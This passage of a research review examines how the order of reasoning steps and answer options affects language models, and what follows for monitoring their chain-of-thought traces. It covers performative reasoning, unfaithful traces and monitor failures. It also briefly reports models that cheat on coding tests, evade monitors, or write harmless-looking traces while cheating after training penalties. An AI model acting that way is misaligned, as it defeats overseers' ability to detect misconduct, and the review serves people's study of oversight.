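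Neither of those models reasons at length. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the American law-school admission test and found that neither shuffling the options nor sampling several responses meaningfully affected performance. The strongest models answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly on the official test, which left little room for either to change their scores.

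### Averaging over swapped orders

A system can counter position bias directly by changing the order of the answer options between runs. *ORCH* (2026) distinguishes this from self-consistency, which repeats the same prompt. The system shuffles the options, asks the question in each order, matches the answer letters to the original options and combines the results. With two options, two runs cover every order, and a fixed preference for the first position helps each option equally.

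*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested four orders on 1,000 medical questions with Google's MedGemma-4B. Voting across the four orders gave the right answer 49.0% of the time, compared with an average of 45.1% for a single order. The model always picked the most probable token, so repeating one order would have given the same answer each time, and the gain must come from varying the order. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper also reports 27.3% accuracy after a random shuffle, which is hard to reconcile with the 45.1% average.

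Longer lists are harder to balance, since eight items have 40,320 possible orders. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model chose among candidate database queries. Even with the best method of combining several orders, its choice was consistent in only 33% of cases when the researchers shuffled the initial list, compared with 13% for random selection.

Steps that the model chooses itself are even harder to shuffle. The software can't reorder arguments that the model hasn't written yet, and starting from a different point may lead the model to write different arguments. Some steps also depend on others, so not every order is possible. Resampling does produce a variety of orders, but the ones the model tends to use appear more often.

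The proportion of traces that start with each side's arguments can decide the vote. Suppose a model finds for the plaintiff in 60% of traces that start with the plaintiff's arguments and in 30% of those that start with the defendant's. If 90% of traces start with the plaintiff's arguments, 57% of verdicts favour the plaintiff, and a majority vote over 101 traces favours the plaintiff about 92% of the time. If half of the traces start with each side, those figures fall to 45% and about 15%. Sampling more traces while 90% still start with the plaintiff's arguments would only make a majority for the plaintiff more likely.

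An experimenter could impose this balance on a dispute with two known sides by putting headings inside the trace. With an open-ended problem, the experimenter must first decide which starting points count as alternatives and how much weight each deserves. Equal weights make sense only if the orders are equally good. In the logic puzzles described earlier, GPT-4-turbo did better with the rules in proof order than in reverse, so averaging over both orders could be worse than using proof order alone.

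## What order effects mean for monitoring a model's reasoning

Earlier experiments show that a model has often made up its mind well before the end of its reasoning trace. This matters to anyone who uses traces to supervise a model, because someone who reads a trace from start to finish will tend to assume that the model decided near the end, after weighing what came before. A monitor is a person or model that reads a trace to detect errors or misconduct. For example, if a coding model passes its tests by cheating, the finished program may look fine while the trace contains the plan to cheat. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists three aims of monitoring: to confirm that a model reasons in a permitted way, to detect misaligned or deceptive reasoning, and to understand how the prompt led to the output. It notes that the last two are possible only as far as the trace reflects what the model actually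 computed.

### Readable, revealing and causal traces

A trace can be readable, disclose what drove the answer, and contain steps that cause the answer, but none of these properties guarantees the others. Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between two suppliers and mentions that her brother owns one of them. The model writes a readable trace comparing prices and delivery times, then recommends the brother's firm. If the family tie drove the choice, the trace discloses this only if it gives the tie as a reason. The price comparison causes the recommendation only if a different comparison could have changed the recommendation. A trace could give the family tie as the deciding reason even if the model would have picked that firm whatever it wrote, in which case none of the trace's steps affected the choice.

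Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, make similar distinctions and add that monitoring also depends on the monitor. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. Removing an activation pattern associated with identifying a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed 5 to 11. This is borderline evidence (p = 0.051) that what the model wrote about flaws was connected to its verdict.

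A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, but its grades matched the human ones only 42% of the time, compared with 53% if it had graded everything "correct". In one case, the DeepSeek model argued that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory, causing an overflow. The jury accepted this, although the overflow can't happen because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. A monitor can therefore fail even when it can see the trace and a reference answer.

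A monitor's success also does not necessarily show that the trace is faithful. In another test by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the prompt cited an authority, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that a trace can be useful evidence for a monitor without faithfully explaining how the model reached its answer.

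Outsiders often can't read the original trace. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI shows users only summaries of its reasoning models' traces. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, the parts that show how the model's view changed and in what order.

### Answers that are present before the argument

*Reasoning Theater* measures how long a model's text lags behind its answer. The researchers took prefixes of traces by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and predicted the model's final answer with a probe that read its activations across the whole prefix, with forced answering, and with a monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read only the text. They told the monitor to infer which option the model was going to choose, without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

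They used MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, where most require several steps of reasoning. For each combination, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises 10 points, from 85% to 95%, while the monitor's rises 55 points, from 40% to 95%. The gap between their rates is then roughly 0.45. If both rise from 35% to 85%, the gap is zero, which suggests that the model is working out its answer as it writes.

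| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, the probe could often predict the model's answer long before the text revealed it. The researchers call such reasoning performative: the model is already confident but keeps writing as if undecided. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe was more than 90% confident of its answer from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times.

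On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek-R1's gap almost disappeared. The probe was trained only on MMLU and was less accurate on GPQA, which could have made the gap look smaller, but forced answering needs no training and gave nearly the same result. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap on GPQA was still about half as large as on MMLU, so difficult questions don't always make the text match the answer.

The instructions to the monitor probably account for some of the MMLU gap. A reader who knows what "New World Order" means can predict the model's choice without reading the trace, but the monitor wasn't allowed to use its own knowledge and had to abstain when in doubt. The gap therefore measures what is in the text so far, not what a well-informed monitor could guess. Early stopping gives better evidence that the answer had settled. When the researchers took the probe's answer as soon as its confidence reached 95%,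 they kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens.

The probe's accuracy also varied with model size. On MMLU, it began near chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, but it was accurate almost from the start for the full 671-billion-parameter model. A large model may simply recall an answer that a small model has to work out. If so, as models improve, their traces on any fixed set of tasks will become less informative about when they decided on an answer.

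Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, looked for answers even earlier, before the model had written anything. They used two tools that translate the activations of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, into words. Among questions the model got right, the answer was already the top word somewhere in the activations for 89% to 92% of single-fact questions and 39% to 63% of questions that needed several facts or steps. A plausible wrong answer was the top word at most 5% of the time. For puzzles about arranging objects in order, the right answer was the top word for only 5% to 7%, less often than a wrong one.

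The answer was readable, but these figures don't show whether the model used it. Another experiment in the same paper shows that information can be readable at a word where changing it rarely changes the answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" was readable both at the word "Dallas" and at the last word of the prompt. Across 40 pairs of such questions about American cities, replacing the state with another one at the city's name made the model answer with the other state's capital 92% of the time. The same replacement at the last word worked at most 8% of the time. Zahedi and colleagues didn't try these replacements on the questions with step-by-step reasoning, so the model may still have relied on its written steps there.

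### Steps that look important and steps that are

Even if a model does need its trace, a monitor has to work out which of several hundred steps made the difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text gives this away. They measured the importance of a step by its advantage:

advantage = P(final answer | prefix, step) − P(final answer | prefix)

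Here "final answer" means the answer the original trace reached. The researchers estimated each probability by resampling the rest of the trace 50 times. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected that it had made a mistake. The sentence "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect on the probability of its final answer. A later sentence suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which did have a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. The wording alone does not show which doubt affected the answer.

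Only 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off were consequential, and the share was lower with thinking on. The other steps may still have been necessary. If a model is almost certain to add two particular numbers next, writing the sum has an advantage near zero, because nearly every continuation would have included it. Advantage identifies the points where a trace could have gone another way, which are the ones that matter for path dependence.

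Du and colleagues then asked four language models with up to 32 billion parameters to judge the importance of each step, and scored them on how well their ratings ranked the consequential steps above the rest. The best judge scored only a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training improved the judges' ratings, but mainly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges rated highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong traces, close to the maximum possible, but only 8% to 16% were in correct traces.

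Part of this contrast may arise because the consequential step in wrong traces was often the one that stated the final answer, which is easy to recognise. The judges were also fairly small, and untrained judges improved with size, so a current frontier model might do better. On these results, though, a monitor that explains why a model reached a correct conclusion will often point to the wrong step.

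A more encouraging result for monitoring is that Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, usually came to favour its wrong answers during its reasoning. It favoured the eventual wrong answer from beginning to end in only 12.4% of wrong traces. The probability of that answer rose gradually in 59% and suddenly in 24%. The researchers had to leave out the longest traces, about a fifth of the total, but in the rest there was usually a stretch of text during which the model could still have reached another answer.

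Du and colleagues also show that a trace can disclose what influenced an answer without affecting the answer itself. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly, and added a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The share of answers that agreed with the hint rose from 37% to 95%, while the share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. A trace that cites the hint would pass a test of disclosure, but in most cases the prompt had already determined the answer and the reasoning didn't change it.

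### How much a voiced doubt tells a monitor

Sentences such as "Wait, that can't be right" look like the clearest sign that a model is still deliberating, and *Reasoning Theater* provides some support for this reading. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 went back on something, reconsidered it or had a new insight. These made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 MMLU traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the rest.

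Most of these turning points came from traces in which the model was less sure, but the paper's abstract goes too far in stating that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The model's overall rate of 3.8% implies that the confident traces contained about 28% of all steps and 15% of all turning points.

A single doubt is therefore modest evidence that a trace is unsure. If a step is equally likely to come from a confident trace or an unsure one, finding a doubt in it raises the probability that the trace is unsure from 50% to 69%. The timing of a doubt is even less reliable. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's doubts tended to come shortly after the probe detected a change, but on GPQA-Diamond they didn't, and in gpt-oss-120b they tended to come before the change. The results also depended heavily on how many steps the researchers counted as "shortly after".

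A monitor should give doubts the least weight once the answer has settled. Scalena and colleagues found that words like "wait" and "but" were about as common after the commitment boundary as before it. This is compatible with the difference reported in *Reasoning Theater*, which compared whole traces and counted changes of course rather than particular words. A late doubt may still lead to a correction, as it did in the geometry problem, but a monitor can't use the number of doubts to judge how carefully the model considered the alternatives. It would have to check whether anything changed after a doubt, for example by forcing an answer before and after it.

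### Biases that don't show in a single trace

A monitor that checks each sentence for errors can miss selective stopping, because every sentence may be accurate even if the model rechecks only unwelcome estimates. If the model revises the same figure five times and stops as soon as it crosses a threshold, a reader should be suspicious. But if the model stops after one welcome estimate, its trace looks exactly like an unbiased model's. The bias would show only if the estimate had been unwelcome, because the model would then have rechecked it. *Value Leakage* points out that nobody can tell from a single response whether that response was biased.

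The bias does show in a large enough sample. In the earlier example of selective stopping, 62.5% of answers fell on the favoured side instead of 50%. A monitor would need roughly 125 traces to have an 80% chance of detecting this with an ordinary significance test. If the rate were 94%, nine traces would be enough. Both figures assume a known unbiased rate of 50%. For most questions that rate is unknown, so the monitor needs matched prompts that reverse which answer is favoured, much as Arcuschin and colleagues posed the same comparison in both directions.

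An order effect is harder to detect in ordinary use because a model may rarely choose one of the orders. In the earlier example, the model usually starts with the plaintiff's arguments, and only ten of every 100 traces start with the defendant's. With 100 traces, the true difference of 30 points in its verdicts would be only about twice its standard error, so a monitor could easily miss it. With 50 traces of each kind, the difference would be more than three times its standard error. Monitoring for order effects therefore requires prescribing the order, not just collecting more traces.

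Order effects seriously limit monitors that watch AI agents, because these monitors usually see one trace for each action. A monitor can look for stated intentions and visible mistakes in that trace, but someone has to run the model again to find out whether it would have acted differently had it started its reasoning from a different step.

### Monitors that are language models

Many monitors are language models, and the order in which they read may affect their verdicts too. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* gives the most relevant figures. Models had to pick the better of two responses, with the better one placed either first or last. The table shows their accuracy on the human-preference dataset where position mattered most.

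| Judge | Better response first | Better response last |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 61% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 65% |

All three DeepSeek models favoured the later response, while GPT-4o and Llama favoured the earlier one. The researchers suggest that reasoning models treat later text as a more considered conclusion because, in their training examples, the reasoning comes first and the answer last. Their evidence is that the DeepSeek models' preference grew when a phrase about stopping to think was placed between the two responses. But DeepSeek-V3 had the strongest bias and isn't a reasoning model, so something else in DeepSeek's training data may be responsible.

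If a monitor has the same tendency, it may give too much weight to the end of a trace, where the model states its conclusion most confidently, and too little to an early step that sent the reasoning in the wrong direction. This is an inference, since the study compared separate responses, not parts of one trace, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. The bias also depended on the task. On ten-option mathematics and chemistry questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was about the same whether the correct option came first or last. A monitor that looks for a calculation error may therefore be less prone to this bias than one that judges whether an argument was fair.

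Developers could test whether order affects a monitor by taking traces that contain independent arguments, giving the monitor each trace with the arguments in two different orders, and counting how often its verdict changes. Giving it the identical trace more than once would show how many of those changes are noise.

### Why monitoring works better on hard tasks

The case for monitoring is strongest when a model can't reach its answer without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond became predictable from its activations and from its text at about the same rate. On ordering puzzles, Gemma had no readable answer until it wrote its reasoning. In experiments by Du and colleagues, almost every response to the difficult AIME problems had at least one consequential step, while fewer responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH-500 problems did. *Learning to Be Monitored* also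 cites earlier work in which models had more trouble evading monitors when a task required written computation. These studies use different methods, so they are unlikely to all share the same flaw.

But a trace can contain invalid reasoning even when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to mathematics problems often came with invalid traces, and more often on harder problems. A monitor that expects every step to follow from the last may therefore raise false alarms on hard tasks, where the trace contains the most information. Hard tasks are also harder to monitor. In the study of security flaws, the jury had everything it needed to assess the code but still accepted an overflow that couldn't happen.

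A hard task can also contain easy decisions. An agent may need thousands of tokens to write a program but hardly any to decide which tool to use. In tests by Datta and colleagues, reasoning almost never changed Qwen3-4B's choice of tool. An agent's reasoning about the program may be fully informative even if the agent chose its tool before giving reasons for it. Monitors therefore need to consider the difficulty of each decision, not just of the whole task.

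Training can also weaken disclosure. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites earlier work in which penalising bad reasoning in the trace during reinforcement learning led to models that cheated on their tasks while writing harmless-looking traces.
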